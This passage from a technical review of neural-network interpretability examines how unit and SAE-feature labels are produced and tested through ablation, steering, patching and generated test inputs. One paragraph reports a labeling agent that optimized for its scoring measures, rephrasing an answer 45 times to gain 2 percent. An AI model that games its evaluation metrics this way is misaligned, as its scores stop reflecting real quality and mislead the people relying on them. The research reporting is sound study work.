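| Digits | rank correlation of 0.095 |
| Ten classes of photographs | rank correlation of −0.428 |
| ImageNet | selective units no more important than others |

In the second network, the more selective units tended to matter less, but this was mostly due to the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the index with mutual information, which is also high for units that distinguish several classes. They concluded that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how networks work.

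Morcos and colleagues measured damage across all classes together, which can hide damage to one. With 1,000 equally common classes, a network that fails on every image of one class loses only 0.1 percentage points of overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) therefore measured accuracy class by class. Removing a single unit often did serious damage to a few classes, and selectivity was a reasonably good predictor of a unit's importance to a specific class. Combining the classes explains less about the results for the two smaller networks, which had only ten classes, so losing one would clearly lower overall accuracy. Morcos and colleagues also point out that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features such as fur or wheels. A fur detector responds to many classes, so it would score low on their index however accurately it detected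 fur.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes another experiment, in which Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training instead of ablating units. The networks did not need selective units, and selectivity sometimes made them worse. But if ordinary training has produced selective units, a network may still rely on them, even though it could have been trained to work without them.

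Hu and colleagues also cite Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, as evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. Dipani and Ratan Murty showed 36 trained networks the images that neuroscientists use to find brain regions selective for faces, bodies and scenes. Trained networks reliably had selective units, while none of 20 untrained ones met the same strict criterion. The researchers then used the networks' activations to predict the responses of those brain regions. The predictions still worked without the selective units, and the selective units alone predicted less well than the whole layer. The units are therefore not needed to predict the brain's responses, but the test does not show whether the network needs them to classify images.

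The study does show that a label such as "face-selective" gives little information about a unit's responses. The label applies both to a unit that responds only to faces and to one that responds to everything but slightly more to faces. Across 515 natural photographs, the face region's average responses correlated at 0.98 between people, after correction for noise. Even in the most brain-like network, the face-selective units fell 0.32 short of the human level.

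### Interpretable units with the expected effects

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) give the best-known evidence on the other side in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They applied Network Dissection to a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, then removed units from its last convolutional layer, which has 512 units. They ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. The four most important units were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree.

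| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| all except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 units nearly eliminated the network's ability to recognize ski resorts but barely changed its overall accuracy. The same was true of the other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent on average. These figures fit the class-by-class reply to Morcos and colleagues. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes matched their labels more closely than units important to one class or none.

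In the ski-resort experiment, the researchers chose units by their effects and then looked at the labels. They did the reverse with a network that generates pictures of churches, removing the 20 units in one layer whose activations best matched the trees in the pictures. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 percent. Buildings stayed as they were, and the network filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. This is a much better test of a label, because the label predicted both what would change and what would not. The label also has limits, since nearly half of the tree area survived without these units.

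When Bau and colleagues activated 20 door units, doors readily appeared on buildings, especially over an existing window, but almost never in trees or in the sky. "Door" is thus an incomplete description of what these units do, because whether they produce a door also depends on the rest of the picture.

In a later experiment, described in Prince, Alvarez and Konkle's *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, removing the units selective for different categories caused distinct recognition deficits. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) reports that suppressing the 10 percent of units most selective for faces impaired face recognition, and that activating face-selective units biased the model towards perceiving faces whatever the input.

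*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) looked for units in language models that were more active when a model reasoned about other people's beliefs. Removing the top 1 percent lowered performance on such problems, as expected. But removing the least active units also lowered it, and removing units chosen for their response to mathematical and other demanding tasks lowered it further. Without these comparisons, the first result would have looked like good evidence for a set of social-reasoning units.

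### Labels based on a unit's effect on the output

If a unit's role in the network is what matters, its label should describe its effects. Huang and colleagues had already reported that neurons labeled by OpenAI's pipeline lacked causal influence on the concepts their labels named. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to label units by their effects on the network's output.

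The first, VocabProj, doesn't require running the model. A language model ends with a matrix U that turns its final activations into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The method applies this matrix to the unit's direction v:

w = U · LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the rescaling the model applies before this step. The largest numbers in w belong to the tokens the unit promotes, and the smallest to those it suppresses. A second language model writes a label from the top and bottom 50 tokens. This method treats the unit as if it wrote directly to the output and ignores the effect of the layers in between, so the labels are worse in early layers.

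The second method, TokenChange, is a real intervention. The researchers run 32 random text excerpts through the model, hold the unit at a high activation, and record which tokens' logits change most on average. They then give the labeling model the 20 tokens whose logits rise most and the 20 whose logits fall most.

The inputs that activate a feature can differ from the outputs it promotes. For example, one feature's top-activating examples concern bidding and competition, so a standard pipeline labels it that way, but the feature promotes "war" in several languages. Together, these findings suggest that the feature helps the model produce phrases such as "bidding war" and "culture war".

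Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether labels describe what activates a unit and how the unit affects the model's output. In the input test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The label passes if the unit's average activation is higher on the first five. A label fails if its unit fires on none of the ten sentences. In the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model writes, and do the same with two randomly chosen units. A judge model then picks which of the three sets of texts matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input test first. "Residual" features come from the running total that each layer adds to, and "layer output" features come from what one part of a layer adds to that total.

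| Source of the label | Gemma-2 2B, residual SAE features | Gemma-2 2B, layer output SAE features | Llama-3.1 8B, residual SAE features | Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
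| All three labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The problem is clearest for neurons, where labels from top-activating examples passed the input test 86 percent of the time but did only slightly better than guessing on the output test. Someone who steers a model with neurons chosen by such labels has little reason to expect the named concept in the output. For the same model, Choi and colleagues generated many labels and chose those that best predicted activations, which raised the input score to 89.8 percent but left the output score low, at 39.0 percent.

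Output-based labels did better on the output test than labels from top-activating examples in most cases, but not for the Llama SAE features. There, labels from top-activating examples scored 71.8 percent, about the same as TokenChange and well above VocabProj. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the test is noisy. It amplifies the unit on every token, often beyond what ordinary text would produce, so it shows what the unit can do to the output, not necessarily what it usually does.

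The researchers also compared input-based and VocabProj labels for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the VocabProj label was a broader version of the input-based one. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. So even when both labels are good, one often includes information that the other leaves out.

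Output-side labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. The team took 1,850 Gemma features that had never fired on Neuronpedia's corpus and wrote prompts based on the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62 percent of the residual features and 9 percent of the others. Most of the activated features fired on a prompt of just two tokens, a start-of-text marker and one of the promoted or suppressed tokens. These features can therefore fire, but it is unclear how often they do in ordinary text.

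### Labels read from internal states

Researchers have also trained language models to put internal states into words. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, argue that top-activating examples lead to superficial labels, which describe what the examples have in common and not what the feature represents. Their method gives the model no examples. It adds the feature's direction v, scaled to length 1, to the activations h at several positions in a fixed prompt:

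h′ = h + α n v

Here n is the average length of the activation vectors at those positions, and α sets how strongly the direction is added. The model then writes an explanation, which it learns to do from up to 48,000 features with known labels. The layers up to the point of injection stay fixed during this training.

For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, a judge found that the new labels agreed with the existing ones for 52.3, 80.5 and 56.1 percent of features in three test sets. The highest figure is for features early in the SAE's list, and the SAE's training prioritizes those features. Agreement was much lower in late layers and in smaller models, and fell to about 4 percent on two of the test sets in the worst case. Adding two directions at once produced an explanation that combined their meanings, which suggests that the model gets some information from the directions.

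But the model learned from labels that Neuronpedia had inferred from top-activating examples, and the test compared its answers with more labels of the same kind. The model therefore learns to predict the labels that reverse inference would produce, without repeating the search through a corpus. If the original labels omit a feature's effect on the output, the model has been rewarded for omitting it too. Meng and colleagues filtered out labels that fitted their examples badly, and they state that agreement with the remaining labels does not establish that an explanation is correct.

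Anthropic's natural language autoencoders avoid that dependence on existing labels. One part turns a layer's activations into a written description, and another rebuilds the activations from the description, so training rewards descriptions that preserve the information in the activations. Neuronpedia has used the first part to label SAE features by giving it a feature's direction, a method the site calls "super unscientific". The first part was trained to describe whole activations, which contain many features at once, so a single direction is an unusual input. Even an accurate description of what the activations contain would not answer Ritchie and colleagues' question about whether the network uses it.

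### Steering as a test of SAE features

Steering shows whether a labeled feature has the effect its label suggests. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built AxBench, a benchmark that compares methods for detecting concepts in Gemma models and steering the models towards them. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activations on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

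AxBench took its concepts from published labels of SAE features and steered with the features that had those labels. A poor result could therefore mean that the features were bad or that the labels described only what made the features fire. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found evidence for the second explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. They scored features separately for how well they reflected the input and how clearly they affected the output, and few features scored high on both. When they discarded features with weak effects on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods that learn from labeled examples.

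### How interventions can mislead

An ablation may have no effect even though the network uses the unit. Suppose two neurons both detect Canada and a later neuron fires if either does. Removing one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) gives this kind of redundancy as a reason to distrust ablating single units, and notes that experiments removing many units together had suggested that selectivity is beneficial after all.

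Networks can also compensate for the loss of a part. Hu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers removed an attention head, a part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Later parts of the model partly made up for the loss, by an amount that varied from input to input. Similarly, when experimenters briefly silenced one side of a mouse brain region that prepares movements, that side's activity soon recovered. It did not recover in time for the movement when they silenced both sides, which showed that each side could restore the other.

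The opposite error is to find an effect where the unit has no such role. In zebra finches, silencing a certain brain region disrupts singing at once, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover their song. The sudden silencing seems to disrupt other circuits that can produce song without the region once they have adjusted. In a network, the effect of removing a unit similarly depends on the value that replaces its activation. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than holding them at zero, although the average might seem less disruptive.

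*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a further problem with directions in activation space. Researchers often test a direction by patching, which means copying the activation along it from one run of the network into another. A network with three neurons shows how this can go wrong. Let x be 1 if the input mentions Canada and 0 if it doesn't. Neurons 1 and 3 have activation x, and neuron 2 is always 0. The output is neuron 3's activation plus twice neuron 2's, so it comes entirely from neuron 3. The direction being tested weights neurons 1 and 2 equally and ignores neuron 3.

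| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No Canada, with the direction's activation copied from a Canada input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada, with the direction set to zero | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The direction fires only on Canada. Copying its activation makes the network answer as if Canada were present, and removing it makes the network answer as if Canada were absent. The direction passes every test so far, yet it plays no part in the network's normal operation. It combines neuron 1, which carries the information but has no effect on the output, with neuron 2, which could affect the output but never varies. Changing the activation along this direction changes both neurons, which forces neuron 2 to values it never normally takes. A researcher could discover this by patching the neurons separately, since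 only neuron 3 would then change the output.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and found cases of it in real language models. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that, under this definition, explanations most researchers would accept also count as illusions, and that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Neither side's arguments undermine the toy example, which shows that a direction can be selective and have the right effect on the output without being what the network uses.

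Even a genuine effect doesn't settle what a unit represents. If amplifying a feature makes a model write about war, the feature might represent war, rivalry, or a common way of completing phrases such as "bidding war". Inferring a role from an effect is itself a reverse inference, so the defenders' advice to name a rival hypothesis applies here too. A fall in performance is weak evidence for any particular role, because disrupting a unit with almost any role could cause it. If trees disappear from a picture while the buildings remain intact, the evidence is stronger, because very few roles would explain that effect.

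## Labels tested on inputs chosen to check them

The four views differ over what a label should mean, and they also predict different results. If the selectivity critique is right, units will often fire on inputs that don't fit their labels. Defenders of comparison would expect labels tested against close alternatives to hold up better. Researchers who attribute the problem to neurons would expect SAE features to have more accurate labels than neurons, and those who tie representation to use would expect even accurate labels to predict a unit's effects poorly. Experiments can therefore address part of the dispute by testing whether labels predict firing on inputs chosen to check them, whether they hold on other data, and whether the usual scores would reveal failures. Since 2023, researchers have tested labels on inputs built for this purpose.

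### Three hundred of the best neuron labels

Huang and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons in the pipeline of Bills and colleagues. They drew 300 neurons at random from the about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, so the labels had a good chance of passing.

They first had to decide what a label predicts, and they treated each label as standing for a set of strings. The label "years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also for phrases such as "the year before 2002". The full set is infinite, so a test has to use a sample of it. A label E is correct for a neuron if, for every test input q,

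a(q) > 0 if and only if q ∈ ⟦E⟧

where a(q) is the neuron's activation and ⟦E⟧ is the set of strings that E stands for.

A label can fail this test in two ways, and Huang and colleagues built a separate set of sentences for each.

1. The neuron may not fire on something that fits the label. To find such cases, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit and wrote a sentence around each one.
2. The neuron may fire on something that doesn't fit. The researchers searched a large corpus for strings on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each string fit the label.

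They checked the sentences by hand, found over 95 percent valid, and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 is bad at judging spelling, so they used a short program to determine which strings fit labels about spelling.

The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The neurons failed to fire on about a third of the inputs that fit their labels, and about half of their firings in the test were on inputs that didn't fit. The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels taken at random from other neurons, so GPT-4's labels did contain information about the neurons.

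The test is strict in counting any activation above zero as firing. Bills and colleagues had claimed only that a high-scoring label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Counting faint activations probably lowers label recall, but it can only raise label precision, so the precision of 0.64 is generous. Recall also depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains, so it doesn't estimate how often a firing would fit the label in ordinary text.

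Among the 300 labels, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). The sample covers only simulation scores from 0.8 to 1, and a sample that included poor labels might have shown a positive relationship. But the high range is still relevant, because people who filter labels by score keep only the high-scoring ones. For example, in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-written text from SAE features and in one version kept only those whose labels scored above 0.7. Their score covers the whole range of activations, so it may be a better guide than the one Huang and colleagues examined.

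### What the neurons fired on instead

Some of the misses are hard to explain if the label is even roughly right.

| Label | Example that made the neuron fire | Example that did not |
|---|---|---|
| days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday |
| four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 |
| the word "most" and comparisons | "most people" | "the most talented artist" |
| reflexive pronouns | themselves | herself |
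| names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking |

The neuron for days of the week also fired consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". The days it missed did not follow "on". The neuron may respond partly to a grammatical pattern that days of the week often fit.

Another neuron had the label "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point". The neuron activated about equally on both. It seems to respond to the size of a change, and a single test with the opposite word would have shown that the label covered only half of the range. Of 100 labels whose neurons fired on the wrong inputs, at least six had this problem with opposites.

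In most of the errors, though, the neuron fired on inputs that shared a clear theme unrelated to the label. Superposition would produce this pattern, so the result supports the researchers who attribute the errors to the neuron.

Huang and colleagues also tried using several neurons at once. For each label, they took the neurons whose labels were closest to it in meaning and trained a linear probe to predict from their activations whether an input fit the label. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons.

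| Neurons in the probe | F1, neurons with similar labels | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Choosing 16 neurons by label was barely better than choosing 16 at random. Information about these concepts seems to be spread so widely through a layer that almost any 16 neurons contain a good deal of it.

### Swapping activations between prompts

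A second experiment tested whether GPT-2 XL uses its neurons as their labels suggest. Huang and colleagues grouped neurons whose labels named the same concept, such as numbers, verbs or locations. These groups included about 80,000 neurons, 27 percent of the total. For each concept, they chose two tasks that depend on it and that the model performs without error, such as converting miles to kilometers or naming a country's capital.

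They then used interchange interventions, a form of patching. For example, if the task is to name the next year, they run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the activations of the chosen neurons, and copy them into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons represent the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. Each task had 256 such pairs of prompts.

They chose neurons at random, by how confidently GPT-4 had labeled them with the concept, or by how well their activations on the test prompts tracked the concept's words. In each case they varied the share of neurons they swapped, from 1 percent to all of them.

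On most tasks, neurons chosen by label had about the same effect as random neurons. Neurons chosen by labels for numbers did better than random ones, but far worse than neurons chosen by their activations. No single neuron changed the model's answers in the expected way on any task.

The results were better for activations than for labels. In the first layer, swapping the 20 percent of neurons whose activations best tracked the concept produced 80 percent of the effect of swapping all the neurons. Selective firing on relevant inputs was therefore quite a good sign that a group of neurons mattered. The experiment doesn't show whether accurate labels would have been as good a sign, because the labels it tested were inaccurate.

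GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and Huang and colleagues caution against extending their figures to other kinds of models. Their test also combines two possible sources of error, the labeling method and the choice of neurons as units, and later work has changed both.

### SAE labels that activate nothing

Newer pipelines do better when tested on ordinary excerpts from a corpus. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average label precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64 for SAE features of a small Llama model. Recall is lower because the labels describe the top-activating examples, while the test also includes weaker ones.

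A harder test is to write new text from the label and see whether it makes the feature fire. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels from Neuronpedia on 300 features in each of six layers. A language model read each label and wrote ten sentences meant to activate the feature strongly. A sentence succeeded if it produced at least half of the highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia. The table gives the percentage of sentences that succeeded for Neuronpedia's default labels, labels that GPT-5 wrote, and the paper's own labels.

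| Model and layer | Default labels | GPT-5 labels | SAEExplainer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 46.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 53.6 |
| Gemma-2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 26.6 |

Requiring half of the maximum activation is a strict test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an easier one, in which sentences that fit the label only have to activate the feature more than other sentences do. Default labels still failed it for 30 to 62 percent of features.

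Some labels fail completely. GPT-5 labeled one Llama feature "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but a sentence full of such verbs ("checks", "signs", "sends") produced an activation of zero. He and colleagues' label for the same feature includes film titles containing the word "Hates", and a sentence with three invented titles of that kind produced an activation of 12.4. The highest activation recorded on Neuronpedia was 3.0, so the top-activating examples GPT-5 had worked from activated the feature far less than other inputs can.

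A label can also fail because the feature fires on inputs the label doesn't cover. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines a feature that fires strongly on passages where a model works through a problem, such as subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation. The feature also fires strongly on a sentence about a sculpture made of a large cube resting on a wide rectangle. It responds to technical and geometric words that are common in reasoning, so its firing does not show that the model is reasoning.

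### Labelers that test their own labels

If a labeling system can write inputs and measure activations, it can correct a label before anyone uses it. In SAGE, a system by Han and colleagues, GPT-5 reads ten top-activating examples and proposes four hypotheses about what the feature responds to. It writes a test text for each hypothesis, checks how strongly the feature fires, and then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries another text. The final label combines the hypotheses that survive.

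One feature of a Qwen model had the label "English negative contractions using 'n't'", a reasonable guess from the examples. SAGE tested the label on "won't" and "don't". Neither word activated the feature, so SAGE narrowed the label to the ending of "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's pipeline on ten features in each of 12 layers, and used GPT-5 to write the labels for both. They measured generative accuracy and predictive accuracy. Generative accuracy is the share of newly written sentences whose activation exceeds half of the maximum, as in He and colleagues' test. Predictive accuracy is a simulation score on excerpts the labeler has not seen.

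| | Neuronpedia, average (range) | SAGE, average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative accuracy | 0.30 (0.09–0.75) | 0.59 (0.23–0.97) |
| Predictive accuracy | 0.64 (0.52–0.70) | 0.71 (0.65–0.83) |

SAGE nearly doubled the first measure and barely changed the second. The single-layer figures are rough because each layer had only ten features, but the direction was the same in almost every layer.

He and colleagues use the same kind of feedback to train a labeling model. The model first learns from Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for a feature, another model writes four texts from each, and training favors the candidate whose texts activate the feature most. The trained model's labels improve on the default ones in every row of the earlier table, although in four of the six layers GPT-5 achieves most of that gain without feedback.

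Both systems test a label mainly by checking for activation on texts that fit it, which measures the label's precision. A system can raise precision by making the label narrower. If a neuron fires on all mentions of Canada, the label "the word 'Ottawa'" would pass every such test but leave out most of what activates the neuron. He and colleagues saw signs of this when their model chose among more candidates. Generative accuracy rose, but the labels described the feature's effect on the output less well, which they attribute to the labels' narrower meaning. SAGE partly guards against this by keeping several hypotheses for each feature.

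A similar system showed no gain. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *Automating interpretability with agents*, first checked Delphi's labels for 50 SAE features of Gemma-2 2B by hand and judged 19 inadequate. Seven had the wrong scope, seven described inputs when the feature was better explained by its effect on the output, three were unclear, and two were false. One of the false labels was "short substrings", for a feature that fires on tokens ending in "u".

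They then built an agent that could write test sentences, look for counterexamples and steer the model. It corrected some of the bad labels. But over 27 features, it averaged 81.6 percent on measures like Delphi's, compared with 83.8 percent for Delphi. Labels score well on these measures if they help a model pick out activating text from a corpus, and the agent learned to optimize for them. In one run it tested four theories about a feature and then rephrased its answer 45 times, which raised its score by 2 percent. Labels by human experts averaged only 67.6 percent, so the measures may be as flawed as the agent.

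SAGE's results conflict with this less than they seem to, because SAGE also gained little on its own corpus-based measure. Experiments seem to improve a label mainly on what those experiments measure.

### Testing labels on generated images

For image classifiers, a text-to-image model can supply the test inputs. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) first set aside neurons with no clear preference. They sort the 20 most activating images for each remaining neuron into groups, and an image-text model picks two concepts for each group from a list. The text-to-image model then generates pictures of each concept. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the neuron strongly enough to rank in its top 1 percent on real photographs.

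One neuron's top images had suggested two labels, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of small round beards had an activation rate of 0.26 and pictures of curly dense coats had a rate of 0.98, so only the second label passed the test.

In ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, the new method's labels had an average activation rate of 86 percent, compared with 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that matches a neuron's images to words, and 45 percent for Network Dissection. The comparison favors the new method, because that method discards concepts with below-average rates before averaging the rest. Without the verification step, its average was 73 percent. Discarding bad labels is useful, but the average leaves out neurons that end up with no labels.

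*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses generated pictures to search for labels as well as to test them. The system starts with ten class names from ImageNet, five of which fit the neuron well. A small language model receives the names and their scores and proposes a new concept, and a generator draws five pictures of it. The concept's score is the neuron's average activation on those pictures. This repeats for ten rounds, after which the language model also proposes a broader concept that covers the best ones. For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting", which scored higher than either.

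About a quarter of the final labels were not in the starting vocabulary, so the search partly overcomes the weakness of Network Dissection's fixed list. Zaigrajew and colleagues scored each label by the probability that a generated picture of the labeled concept activates the neuron more than an ordinary image does. LINE averaged 0.95 over six networks, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect.

LINE and this test used the same picture generator, which could favor LINE. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also ran a test without generated pictures, in which an image-text model rated how well each real photograph fit the label. LINE again came first overall, but the average correlation between these ratings and the neurons' activations was only about 0.05. A low correlation is expected, because the model's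 ratings are rough and most concepts are absent from most photographs. Even so, a label can describe images that almost always activate a neuron and still account for very little of the neuron's activity.

### Similar images that leave the neuron inactive

Top-activating images often have several things in common. If a neuron responds to spider webs, most of its top images will also show spiders, and a labeler that sees only those images may well choose "spider". Contrastive labeling adds similar images that activate the neuron weakly. In this case they could include photographs of spiders without webs, which would be evidence against "spider". This applies the defenders' advice to compare a hypothesis with a named rival.

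Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each of a neuron's 30 top images with the most similar image that activates the neuron less than average. An image-text model turns every image into a vector of length 1. For a top image p and its partner n, they compute

v = p − γ (p · n) n

The product p · n measures how similar the two images are, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of their shared content to subtract. The label is the phrase whose vector best matches the combined result for all pairs.

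Suppose s and w are perpendicular directions for "spider" and "web". A top image is 0.8s + 0.6w, and its partner shows only a spider, so n = s. Without subtraction, "spider" matches the image better than "web", by 0.8 to 0.6. Subtracting with γ = 1 removes the spider part and leaves v = 0.6w, so "web" matches better. In the real case behind this example, other methods produced "spider" or "garden spider", while Bouanani and colleagues got "spider web", which activated the neuron much more strongly.

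The average gains are smaller than this case suggests. Pictures generated from the method's labels activated neurons 6 percent more than pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels, and 14 percent more than those generated from the same method's labels when it used no contrasting images. Another method, which fits labels to a neuron's entire range of activations, better predicted activations on real photographs.

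Subtraction can also go too far. One feature responded to elephants, and the contrasting images showed other animals in similar places. Full subtraction removed most of the animal content the images shared, and the resulting label was "elephant tree", a kind of plant. Subtracting half (γ = 0.5) gave "African elephant". Full subtraction also produced consistently worse labels than subtracting half on photographs of skin lesions, where the contrasting images were almost identical to the top ones. The best labels for these photographs came from subtracting half and having a language model propose candidates based on both sets of images. For one feature, other methods gave the photographic technique as the label. The contrasting photographs used the same technique, so this approach gave "longitudinal nail streaks" instead.

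### Whether a vague label can be wrong

All these tests assume that one can tell which inputs fit a label. Huang and colleagues doubt that this is always possible. One of GPT-4's labels is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". No experiment with question marks could count against this label, because a defender could cite "specifically" if the neuron doesn't fire on them and "sentence-ending punctuation" if it does. More than 30 percent of the labels for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include mozzarella or lasagna.

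The objection about vagueness applies more to borderline cases than to clear ones. The label about periods may be unclear about question marks, but it does predict firing on periods, and Thursday is clearly a day of the week. Huang and colleagues removed ambiguous sentences before they counted errors, so vagueness can't explain their results.

Some failures are hard to interpret because the label is vague. Neuronpedia labeled one feature "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". He et al. report that a sentence about HTML buttons did not activate it, while a sentence about the programming language Dart did. Dart is used for web development, among other things, so the label was arguably true, but it was too broad for anyone to predict from it what would activate the feature.

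He and colleagues also measured how often labels are too generic to tell features apart. They compared 2,000 features of a Llama model in pairs, took the 10 percent of pairs whose directions were least alike, and measured what share of those also had labels among the 10 percent most alike. If labels were unrelated to directions, the share would be 10 percent. It was 15.9 percent for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7 percent for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.7 percent for He and colleagues' own. Two of the default labels were "technical terms related to web development and design" and "technical terms related to databases and software development".

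One response to vague labels is to discard them. Meng and colleagues instructed the model that filtered their training data to be conservative about labels such as "things", "terms" and "important words". Huang and colleagues suggest going further by writing labels in a programming language or another formal notation. English has the advantage that readers don't have to learn a special language, but they argue that a stricter kind of English would lose it, so a notation that already has exact rules may be better. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes up this idea with a structured language that combines patterns of wording and meaning with rules about context and quantity. In its tests, these labels were as accurate as ordinary English ones, and shorter and more consistent. A formal notation can settle whether "specifically periods" excludes question marks, but someone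 still has to decide whether lasagna counts as related to pizza.

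## Labels tested on other corpora, languages and scripts

Most of the tests described so far used inputs from the corpus used to write the label, or new inputs written to fit the label. But people apply labels more widely. They may take a label that a model wrote from English web pages and use it to monitor conversations in Polish or search medical records.

How often a label fails depends on what has changed. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) gives the best-controlled figures. SAE features chosen because they fired on a sentence in both English and Russian failed to fire on 7 to 15 percent of English rewordings and 20 to 35 percent of Serbian versions. Labels of SAE features seem to lose less accuracy when only the subject changes and the text stays in English, but the apparent meaning of a single neuron can change completely from one corpus to another.

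### Three causes of failure

Suppose a researcher labels a unit "Canada" after reading its top-activating examples in a news corpus, and the label then predicts badly elsewhere.

The label may be too broad. Perhaps the unit fires only on Canadian politics, which made up most of the news about Canada. In that case, the label was already wrong on the news corpus, but the researcher couldn't see this until the unit didn't fire on a travel guide to Canada.

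The unit may fail to generalize. It might fire on Canada in every English context but not when a Polish text mentions "Kanada", and a better description of the unit would not change that.

The base rate may have changed in the new corpus. If the unit also fires on ice hockey, the label's recall will be lower on a sports site, while its precision stays the same.

Label precision can be low because the label is too broad or because the unit doesn't generalize, and the score alone doesn't show which. One way to find out is to change an input's form while keeping its meaning fixed. Another is to look for a narrower label that fits. He and colleagues did this for a feature that was labeled "web development" but responds to the programming language Dart, so the problem was only in the label.

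### Neuron 221 of BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for meaningful neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They ranked sentences by a neuron's activation at a special token that BERT adds to each sentence. Researchers often treat the activations at that token as a summary of the whole sentence.

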